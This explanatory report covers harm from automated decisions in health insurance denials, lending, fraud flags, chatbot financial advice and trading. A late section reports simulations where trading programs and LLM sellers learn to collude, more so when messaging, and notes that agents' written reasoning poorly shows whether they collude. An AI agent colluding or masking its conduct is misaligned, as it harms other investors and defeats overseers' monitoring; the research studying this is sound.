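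Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were also wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a wrong denial and every failed one confirms a right one, then

share of denials that were wrong = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Appeal figures give the share of denials that patients appealed (*a*) and the share of those appeals they won (*r*), but not the share of unappealed denials that were wrong (*u*). Potter cites figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, when patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 120 appeals and about 96 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if the other 880 were all correct, to 97.6%, if they were all mistaken.

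The plaintiffs' own figures are even less informative. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. The 0.2% also comes from a different market. The complaint's footnote cites a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which mostly cover people under 65.

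Patients and their doctors presumably appeal the denials they most expect to overturn, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate among all denials. But some people with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal, and a patient in a nursing facility may get only two days' notice before payment stops. Some denials are also reversed because the doctor sends records the first reviewer never had, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

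An error rate for nH Predict would have to include its predictions for patients whose cover continued, so even an accurate error rate for denials would not be the tool's error rate. And if the company's account is right, any wrongful denials were physicians' errors rather than the tool's.

Federal health inspectors had independent physicians review a random sample of the denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered all kinds of care and wasn't specific to nH Predict, but because it was random, 13% is a far better guide to how often denials are wrong than 80% or 90%. If the same rate applied to the 3.2 million requests that plans denied in 2023, more than 400,000 of those denials would have been wrong.

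### The Senate investigation

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found a large rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials while the company was automating its reviews. The staff obtained documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The staff accused all three insurers of "intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits" (American Hospital Association, 2024).

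The increase in the denial rate is well documented and is a good reason to investigate. When Elkins ordered the company to produce older documents, she cited the report as showing that the rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But she was deciding which documents were relevant, not whether the algorithm caused the denials, and the timing doesn't show that it did.

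When UnitedHealthcare hired naviHealth, it got new reviewers, new procedures and a new manager for post-acute care along with the software, and any of these could have raised denials. Axios (2024) reported that the insurer was also introducing automated processes in prior authorisation as its denial rate climbed, so even if automation raised denials, nH Predict may not have been responsible. LeadingAge, which represents non-profit nursing homes and other providers of care for older people, pointed to huge increases in the number of requests. If many of the additional requests were for patients with weaker cases, the denial rate would have risen under the old system too. 2020 is also a poor baseline, because insurers relaxed some of their authorisation rules early in the pandemic.

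The Senate's figures also measure something different from the main complaint in the lawsuit. They count refusals before care began, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying partway through his stay. They also cover all post-acute care, including rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. The tool could therefore have cut many stays short without affecting the figures, or the figures could have doubled for reasons unrelated to it.

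A better test would compare the two kinds of facility. If the tool increased denials, they should have risen more after July 2019 in skilled nursing facilities than in the hospitals where naviHealth didn't use it. Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about policies at those hospitals because the tool wasn't used there. That makes sense for a contract dispute, but it may make the comparison harder.

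Concern about these denials is now bipartisan. According to LeadingAge, a Democratic and a Republican senator wrote to the same three insurers on 15 July 2026, after the health department's inspector general found that prior authorisation was still obstructing post-acute care and that the problem was getting worse in some cases.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In an earlier case, a doctor's approval was reportedly a formality. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that Cigna used to check claims for certain tests and procedures after patients had had them. The software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover that test or procedure. If they didn't match, it put the claim in a batch for denial. A Cigna doctor then signed the batch, reportedly without opening the patients' files.

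According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of physicians' time in total. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and Potter wrote in September 2026 that Cigna was still fighting the case.

Cigna replied that PxDx simply matched codes, involved no AI, and sped up payment for routine claims. It added that nobody was denied care, since the patients had already had their tests. Cigna is probably right that PxDx was not AI, and matching codes can be accurate, but patients could still be billed for the tests. The decisions were also in effect automated, even though they carried a doctor's name, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't notice that a patient had an unusual reason for a test.

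### Rules that reserve denials to people

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage from January 2024. Plans must now base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. They generally can't apply stricter criteria than traditional Medicare. Before a plan denies care on medical grounds, a physician or another suitable health professional must review the decision.

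In February 2024 CMS told insurers that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but may not end that care on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. This guidance forbids the use of nH Predict that the plaintiffs allege and permits the use that the company describes. The word "alone" leaves room for a wide range of uses between these two, in which a physician reassesses the patient but the prediction still influences when the physician does so and what they expect to find. CMS proposed further safeguards on plans' use of AI in late 2024 but did not adopt them in its final rule of April 2025.

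Several US states have gone further. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own circumstances, and the tool may not base its output solely on group data. Texas followed in September 2025 with a law that bars automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly", though insurers may still use them for administration and fraud detection. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally and exercise independent judgment. European law has dealt more with how insurers price health cover.

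The duty to consider the individual patient is more useful than the requirement that a clinician make the decision, because California already allowed only clinicians to deny care on medical grounds when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. But none of these laws sets a minimum time for the review. To enforce them, a regulator would need the insurers' logs of how long each reviewer had the file open and how often the reviewer overruled the software.

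These laws still let insurers automate approvals, which seems sensible because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without care. Quick approvals also help both patients and insurers. But once software approves all the easy cases, the physician knows that it did not approve any of the files that reach her, and she may come to treat that as a recommendation to deny.

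State laws also don't protect many of the patients in this section. The Medicare provision that Tunheim applied overrides state law on Medicare Advantage plans, except for rules on licensing and solvency, so SB 1120 probably wouldn't have helped a Californian in Lokken's position. State insurance law mostly doesn't apply to large employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, either.

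### WISeR, Medicare's own pilot

While CMS was limiting how private plans use algorithms, it decided to try AI-assisted authorisation in traditional Medicare. Its pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run for six years. It covers a few services that CMS considers prone to overuse or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. It excludes emergency care and hospital stays.

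Technology companies review the requests for prior authorisation with AI and other tools. The software may help to approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one. Doctors whose requests fail can send them again with more evidence as often as they like. Doctors can also skip prior authorisation, but a reviewer then checks the claim before Medicare pays it.

The list of services is cautious, since few patients are harmed by waiting a week for knee surgery. The payment scheme is less cautious, because CMS pays each company a share of the spending its reviews avert, adjusted for the quality of its work. A company therefore earns more when its clinicians refuse more, the same incentive that Senate staff blamed for denials in Medicare Advantage. CMS can audit the companies and penalise poor performance, but that will only work if its auditors can tell which refusals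 were wrong.

To evaluate WISeR, CMS could have independent clinicians review a random sample of refused requests, as the federal inspectors did for Medicare Advantage, and check what happened to the patients who never got the treatment. CMS could learn much more this way than from spending or resubmission rates. A fall in spending would not by itself show that WISeR works, because refusing necessary treatment also saves money. A low resubmission rate would not show it either, because some doctors and patients will give up.

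## What harm has automated lending and financial advice caused?

Some US states now require a clinician to review any refusal of care, but a US lender can refuse a loan without anyone reading the application. Lending is easier to study than medicine in one respect, because most loans end in repayment or default. Researchers can use these outcomes to check whether an algorithm judged borrowers correctly and whether a person would have done better.

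### From application to decision

Suppose a graduate asks an online lender to refinance $10,000 of student debt. The lender collects her application and credit report, then applies automatic rules, often called knockout rules. These reject anyone who fails a single condition, such as a minimum income, regardless of the rest of their file. If she passes, a model turns her data into a score that reflects her risk of default. The lender rejects applicants who score below a cut-off and uses the score to set the interest rate for the others. Some lenders let staff override the decision or the rate.

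A mistake in the score can therefore cost her money even if she gets the loan. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, describe a US lender whose prices depended on the share of each loan it expected to lose. If the graduate has a 10% chance of defaulting when she still owes $6,000, and the lender would then recover $1,000, its expected loss is

10% × ($6,000 − $1,000) = $500,

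or 5% of the loan. The real calculation adds up a term like this for every period of the loan. The lender then aimed for a higher return on loans with a higher expected loss. A borrower whose risk it overestimated would pay too much, and she would probably never find out.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, Earnest Operations, a US student-loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its model, its knockout rules and its staff's overrides, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), a statement from the state attorney general's office. The details come from the settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations, and no judge has decided whether it broke the law.

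The most discussed allegation concerns the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included this rate in each applicant's score. The attorney general alleges that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points for it, which led to fewer approvals and worse terms. This is disparate impact, in which a rule or model that appears neutral disadvantages a protected group.

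Until June 2023, under one of its knockout rules, Earnest automatically refused anyone without US citizenship or a green card, which gives permanent residence. It did so before applicants had submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay.

The attorney general also objected to how Earnest's staff overrode the model. Company policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any decision that departed from the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice change both decisions and prices alone. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no practice for recording these exceptions, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, staff discussed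 individual underwriters' biases.

Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. It also designed a later model at least partly to reproduce the decisions of its refinancing business, so any bias in those decisions could have carried over. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any.

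Refused applicants didn't always learn the real reason. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's staff chose them from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out some of the educational factors that the models used, so staff picked another reason. When software meant to generate the reasons failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had done so.

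Besides the payment, Earnest agreed to:

- stop using the cohort default rate and school rankings in its models;
- drop the immigration rule;
- test its models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update;
- keep an inventory of its models and retain records of its decisions for four years;
- control and document overrides by staff;
- set up an internal oversight team to which any employee can report concerns about bias;
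- make sure that refusal notices give the real reasons;
- report to the attorney general on its compliance, with annual reports for three years after the first.

The settlement document doesn't estimate how many people Earnest wrongly refused or overcharged, so it is better evidence of weak controls than of how much harm resulted. The law firm Frost Brown Todd, in *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, presents the case as an example of states enforcing fair-lending law while the federal government retreats from disparate-impact claims.

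### How a neutral input disadvantages a group

An invented example shows how the cohort default rate could have this effect without any mention of race. A lender approves everyone who scores at least 600, then starts deducting 30 points from applicants whose college has a high default rate. Two groups of 1,000 people apply, with identical scores before the deduction. At every score level, 10% of the applicants in group A and 40% of those in group B went to such a college.

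| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 630 or more before the deduction | 700 | 700 |
| Score of 600 to 629 | 200 | 200 |
| Score below 600 | 100 | 100 |
| Approved without the deduction | 900 | 900 |
| Refused because of the deduction | 20 | 80 |
| Approved with the deduction | 880 | 820 |

The deduction changes the decision only for people who scored between 600 and 629. It creates a gap of six percentage points between two groups whose scores were identical. Four of every five people it excludes are in group B.

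According to Coots and colleagues, a US lender may keep a deduction that causes such a disparity only if it can show that the deduction is necessary to judge creditworthiness. If the 100 refused applicants would have repaid as reliably as others with the same original score, the lender has turned away good customers without any benefit. If they would have defaulted more often, the deduction makes the score more accurate, but it still penalises each of them for what other people from their college did.

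Removing race from the data can't solve this problem, because the data never included race. The lender would have to compare approval rates between groups to notice the gap. But lenders often can't ask applicants about their race, so they estimate it from names and addresses.

### LLMs given matched loan files

LLMs raise the same concern because they might infer race from the names and addresses in a loan file. Researchers can test for this by giving a model two copies of a file that differ only in a detail that signals race. These experiments can reveal a risk before a lender deploys the model, but they don't measure harm to real applicants.

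In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took real US mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked LLMs whether to approve each loan and at what rate. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. With the main model, GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns. Disparities also appeared when only a name or a city hinted at race.

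Applicants' names seem to have largely stopped affecting newer models' decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. It approved 27.27% of those with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. It decided the two applications differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

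Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For lending, they put each of 12 consumer credit files under 40 names and had the models rate the applicants, approve or refuse them, and rank them in groups of four. They did the same for hiring and medical triage. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant differences in their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups. Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference they measured. Their ranking test for lending could still have missed a penalty of up to about an eighth of a place.

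*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that, in hiring, GPT-3.5-turbo strongly favoured white applicants, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black applicants, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. A lender therefore can't assume that the results of a bias test still hold after a model upgrade.

The most recent lending experiment was much less reassuring, but it varied the applicant's neighbourhood rather than their race. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once with the original area's details and once with those of a nearby, mostly white area with similar incomes. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

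Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often than the same applications altered to appear to come from a white area. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. A version of Llama adapted for finance also showed a large gap, refusing 50.4% and 37.3% respectively.

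The fourth model, Mistral, refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it cited "Other" in 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other" as a reason. A lender that tested only Mistral's approval rates would have missed this difference in reasons.

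These gaps may be larger than a real lender would see. The files stated the neighbourhood's share of minority residents outright. They also contained no credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The models were much smaller than the ones Vohra and Ravikiran tested, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't use the prompt format the models were trained to use. It would be useful to repeat the neighbourhood test with a leading 2026 model and complete files.

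Telling a model to be fair does not reliably remove bias. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. But when Agarwal and colleagues told Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood, its average gap fell only from 12.0 to 5.6 points. When they told it to act as a fair-lending examiner, the gap rose to 14.1.

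### Are human lenders any better?

An algorithm can be biased and still make better decisions than the people it replaced. The strongest evidence on default comes from a randomised experiment in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared loans from 140,000 applications randomly assigned to either an algorithm or human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, or about 93 defaults for every 100 on the same number of human-underwritten loans.

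People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complicated ones. This casts doubt on the approach of banks that automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to staff. However, some of the software's extra profit came from charging borrowers higher interest rates.

Automation can also remove opportunities for people to discriminate. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave US small businesses emergency loans during the pandemic. The government guaranteed every loan, so lenders couldn't justify a refusal by the risk of default. An online marketplace sent about 280,000 applications to different lenders more or less at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan from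 a conventional lender, but there was no gap at the highly automated online lenders.

Howell and colleagues also followed small banks that automated their processing partway through the programme. The share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that hadn't automated. Part of the increase came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas. The rest suggests that staff had been discriminating, especially since the effect was larger in places with more racial animosity. But these banks had automated paperwork such as verifying payroll, not predictions of who would default, so the study shows that reducing human discretion can help, but not that credit scores are fair.

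*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data on ordinary US mortgage lending. It found that automated systems that don't see race were less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and higher debts relative to the property's value. Such differences explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, leaving one or two percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues think that risks missing from their data account for at least some of the remainder.

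A lender can approve people fairly and still overcharge some of them. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

Coots and colleagues had unusually good data on loan pricing. A lender that made its decisions without any human involvement gave them the repayment records of 79,251 personal loans from 2019, along with the data its model had used. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn roughly the same return from each group of borrowers, or slightly more from riskier groups if it wants extra reward for risk. This lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, even though men were riskier. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

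So the lender appears to have overcharged women and given Black borrowers a relatively good deal. The researchers traced both effects partly to errors in predicted risk. They couldn't see the lender's own risk scores, so they trained a model on the same data. That model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers'. The data didn't record race or gender; the platform had estimated both from names and addresses. The main analysis covered only people who got loans, so it offers little evidence about who was wrongly refused.

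Adding race and gender to the model would correct these errors, but fair-lending law forbids it. A lender that obeys the law can therefore keep charging women too much.

### The Apple Card inquiry

An investigation did not support the best-known accusation of sexist lending software. In November 2019, a few months after Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, customers complained on social media that Goldman gave women lower credit limits than men. The New York State Department of Financial Services interviewed witnesses and applicants and analysed data on about 400,000 New York applicants (Crowdfund Insider, 2021). In March 2021 it announced that it had found no unlawful discrimination, intentional or through disparate impact, according to the law firm Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021).

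This is much better evidence than the complaints, which could only compare a few people's credit limits. A couple who share a bank account may still have very different credit histories.

The regulator did find fault with how the companies treated customers. Banking Dive reported that poor customer service and an apparent lack of transparency had undermined trust in the decisions. Approved customers had to wait six months to appeal their credit terms, a policy the companies later changed. A customer who can't get an explanation or an appeal can't tell whether a limit that looks unfair really is.

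### Fraud flags and frozen accounts

A wrong fraud flag can do more immediate harm than a refused loan, because it can cut a customer off from money she already has. Even an accurate filter will flag many honest customers, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers are fraudsters, and its filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest customers. It will flag 900 fraudsters and 9,990 honest people. If the bank freezes every flagged account, about eleven in twelve of the people it locks out will be honest.

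During the pandemic, Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for several US states. In July 2022 two federal regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it a total of $225 million. According to the Bureau, the bank had stopped properly investigating reports of fraud in late 2020 and relied instead on an automated filter with a simple set of flags. The bank froze the accounts of people who were entitled to their benefits, including some who had contacted it because a thief had taken their money. The bank settled, so no court tested these findings. The filter was crude by the standards of modern AI, but a better one would still need someone to investigate the cases it flagged.

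Stolen money can be gone within minutes, so speed is a good reason to let software stop a suspicious payment. It is a much weaker reason to let software close an account, because the bank can hold the payment and have a person investigate before it does anything permanent. The investigation has to be quick to protect customers, since someone who lives on benefits may be unable to buy food while she waits.

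Closures are also hard to challenge. Rules against tipping off suspected money launderers can prevent a bank from telling a customer why it closed her account. European law lets people contest some automated decisions, but an honest customer can't easily rebut a suspicion without knowing what it is. Complaints alone don't show how often banks wrongly close accounts, because some come from people the bank was right to suspect. Rechecking a random sample of closed accounts, as federal inspectors did with Medicare Advantage denials, would give a much better estimate.

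### Wrong advice from chatbots

Chatbots have given people wrong answers about money, but these do harm only if someone acts on them. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the software company Column Tax gave leading models all the information needed to complete simplified US federal tax returns, and the best model got fewer than a third right. Also in 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. Neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed out that the allowance, the amount a person can put into tax-free savings each year, was only £20,000. Both tests used models that are now out of date, and current ones are probably much better at such questions.

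The ISA question also shows how a chatbot can reinforce a customer's mistake, much as diagnostic models repeated the errors in a clinician's notes. A chatbot can also give harmful advice when the customer leaves out an important fact. Suppose a man in Britain with several debts asks which to pay first and lists only the balances and interest rates. A chatbot might reasonably tell him to start with the credit card, but if he is also behind on his rent, he could lose his home by following that advice. The chatbot may not ask about rent before answering, as a good debt adviser would.

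Greubel and colleagues' index-fund experiment showed that people act on a chatbot's financial advice. But the researchers had set up their chatbot to promote the worse fund, so the result shows how persuasive a chatbot can be. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot leads people to make worse choices.

None of these three studies followed people's real finances, so they don't show how much money customers have lost. Press stories about people who paid a tax penalty or made a bad investment after asking a chatbot may well be true, but they don't show how common such losses are, or how many people avoided a mistake because a chatbot warned them. A bank that offers its own chatbot is in a better position to find out, because it can compare the advice each customer received with what the customer then did with the money.

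## What can go wrong when trading systems and AI agents act without approval?

While a lender that wrongly refuses a borrower usually has days to correct the mistake, a firm whose trading software goes wrong may have only minutes. Most of the firm's loss can occur before anyone understands the fault. The best-documented example of this predates today's AI.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

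Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July its staff installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

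When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the signal started the old function, which kept sending orders because its stopping mechanism no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

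Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the morning's average pace, the position would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

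Staff then looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which started the old function there too.

SMARS was conventional software that followed fixed instructions, so the case is not evidence of how good or bad AI decisions are. But it shows how little a human on the loop can do when software acts faster than people can diagnose a fault. Knight's staff could see the position and could have disconnected the system, but they had no instructions about when to do so. An automatic stop would have limited the loss even if no one knew the cause.

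### When automated sellers react to one another

Losses can also grow when every program works as its owner intended. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated selling deepened a fall in US share prices that briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026).

A simple model shows the mechanism. Suppose many funds limit their losses with programs that sell when prices fall. Each 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by a further *k*%, those sales trigger more, and so on. An initial fall of 1% then grows to

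1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) per cent.

The total fall is 2% if *k* is 0.5 and 10% if *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, the selling continues until new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading. No fund has made an error, and each fund's rule might look sensible when reviewed on its own. The size of the fall depends on how many programs sell at the same moment, and AI could change that number.

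### The channels, and the evidence for each

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examined how AI might threaten the financial system as a whole. They wrote for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors such threats in the EU. They call their list of AI's dangerous features speculative and incomplete. The table sorts the main ways AI could threaten the system by the kind of evidence for each.

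| Channel | How losses could spread | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms use the same model | One flaw gives them all the same wrong answer | Simulated |
| Firms make similar trades | Even with different models, they buy or sell together | Simulated, with mixed results |
| Systems react to one another | One program's sales trigger another's | Observed with conventional algorithms; simulated with AI |
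| Firms depend on a few suppliers | One outage or bad update stops them all | Observed with ordinary software; argued for AI |
| Programs learn unintended behaviour | Trading programs hold back from competing, at other investors' expense | Simulated |

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled millions of Windows computers worldwide, and people had to repair each one by hand. A bank that relied on one AI supplier for fraud checks, customer service and trading could be hit by a similar failure at its supplier, but Cecchetti and colleagues don't report a case of this.

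They rank a different problem first, the difficulty of monitoring AI, because it could worsen all five sources of systemic risk they consider. The ranking is based on the number of sources affected and doesn't measure how large each danger is. They note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, since prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. They think regulators' existing tools are probably sufficient if adjusted for greater speed and scale.

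### Can trading programs learn to collude?

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes the best-known simulation of unintended behaviour. In the simulation, a few traders know what an asset is really worth and can profit from the gap between that value and its price. Heavy trading closes the gap, so they would all earn more if everyone traded less. Human traders would normally have to agree to do this, which competition law forbids.

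Dou and colleagues replaced the traders with programs that use Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action earns. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

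The programs came to collude in two ways. In markets with little random trading and inefficient prices, they learned to punish cheating. If the price moved suspiciously far, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. In other markets, the cause was a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive order sometimes loses money through bad luck, and a program may then stop using it, even if it was a good order, and never correct its low estimate of it. If the order does well through good luck, the program keeps using it and corrects its estimate. Over time, the programs abandon too many aggressive orders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

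Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a way to tell enforced collusion from the learning flaw. They copied a running simulated market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. With two Q-learning traders, trading volumes had moved 86% of the way from the competitive level to that of a full cartel. Yet the rival didn't react at all, and the cheater gained 23% of a normal period's profit. The apparent cartel therefore came from the learning flaw, and nobody was enforcing it. Their trading test used a standard model with efficient prices, so it doesn't rule out punishment in the less efficient markets where Dou and colleagues found it.

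A regulator who looked for threats between these traders would find none, but a developer could correct how they learn, which removed the bias in the simulation. Tran and Yu also tested LLMs without special training for the task. Only one of the nine in a pricing game punished a rival for undercutting it. Most of the agents that wrote about starting a price war never started one, so an agent's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it is colluding.

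LLM agents that can talk to one another are more worrying. In the simulated auctions of *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), LLM sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages. They colluded less when a regulator oversaw them and more when an authority figure pressured them.

All of this evidence comes from small, simplified markets. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and they gave every trader the same algorithm with identical settings, which makes collusion easier. They report that Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, said high-speed trading programs were already cooperating without human input, but his statement is not a measurement.

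### Following the crowd, or thinking alike

Herding, in the strict sense, means ignoring one's own information to copy other people. LLMs seem to do it less than finance professionals. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave four LLMs a task that other researchers had given to 32 finance professionals. Each participant received a private clue about an asset's value, saw what earlier participants had done, and decided whether to trade.

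The LLMs followed their private clue in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They ignored it because of other people's trades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. The LLMs relied too heavily on their own clue, since other people's trades can contain useful information.

This is mildly reassuring about bubbles, but the experiment gave each trader a different clue. In a real market, thousands of agents may read the same news article and draw the same conclusion. They would then sell together without copying anyone. One of Hansen and Lee's variations suggests how this could go wrong. When they used red for good news and green for bad, the LLMs made very few rational decisions. This might have confused a human trader too, but all the banks that used the same models would have made the same mistakes.

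Adding more agents does little to dilute an error they share. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, they carry as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten LLM forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By this formula, their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, and even a thousand of them would be worth less than 1.5.

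Buying from different suppliers may not help much either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that two highly capable models from different companies acted more alike than two weak models from the same company. A plausible reason is that good models converge on the same answer. This is harmless when the answer is right but dangerous when it is wrong, and it is hard to find those cases in advance.

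*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) reached a similar result with a model of AI wealth advisers. Each adviser checks its clients' risk against shared market data and sells if the risk is too high. These sales change the prices used in the next check. Spreading clients across more AI providers didn't reduce market-wide selling, but making the automated rules less synchronised did. A regulator could therefore achieve more by having advisers check risk at different times, or sell at different thresholds, than by requiring a variety of AI models.

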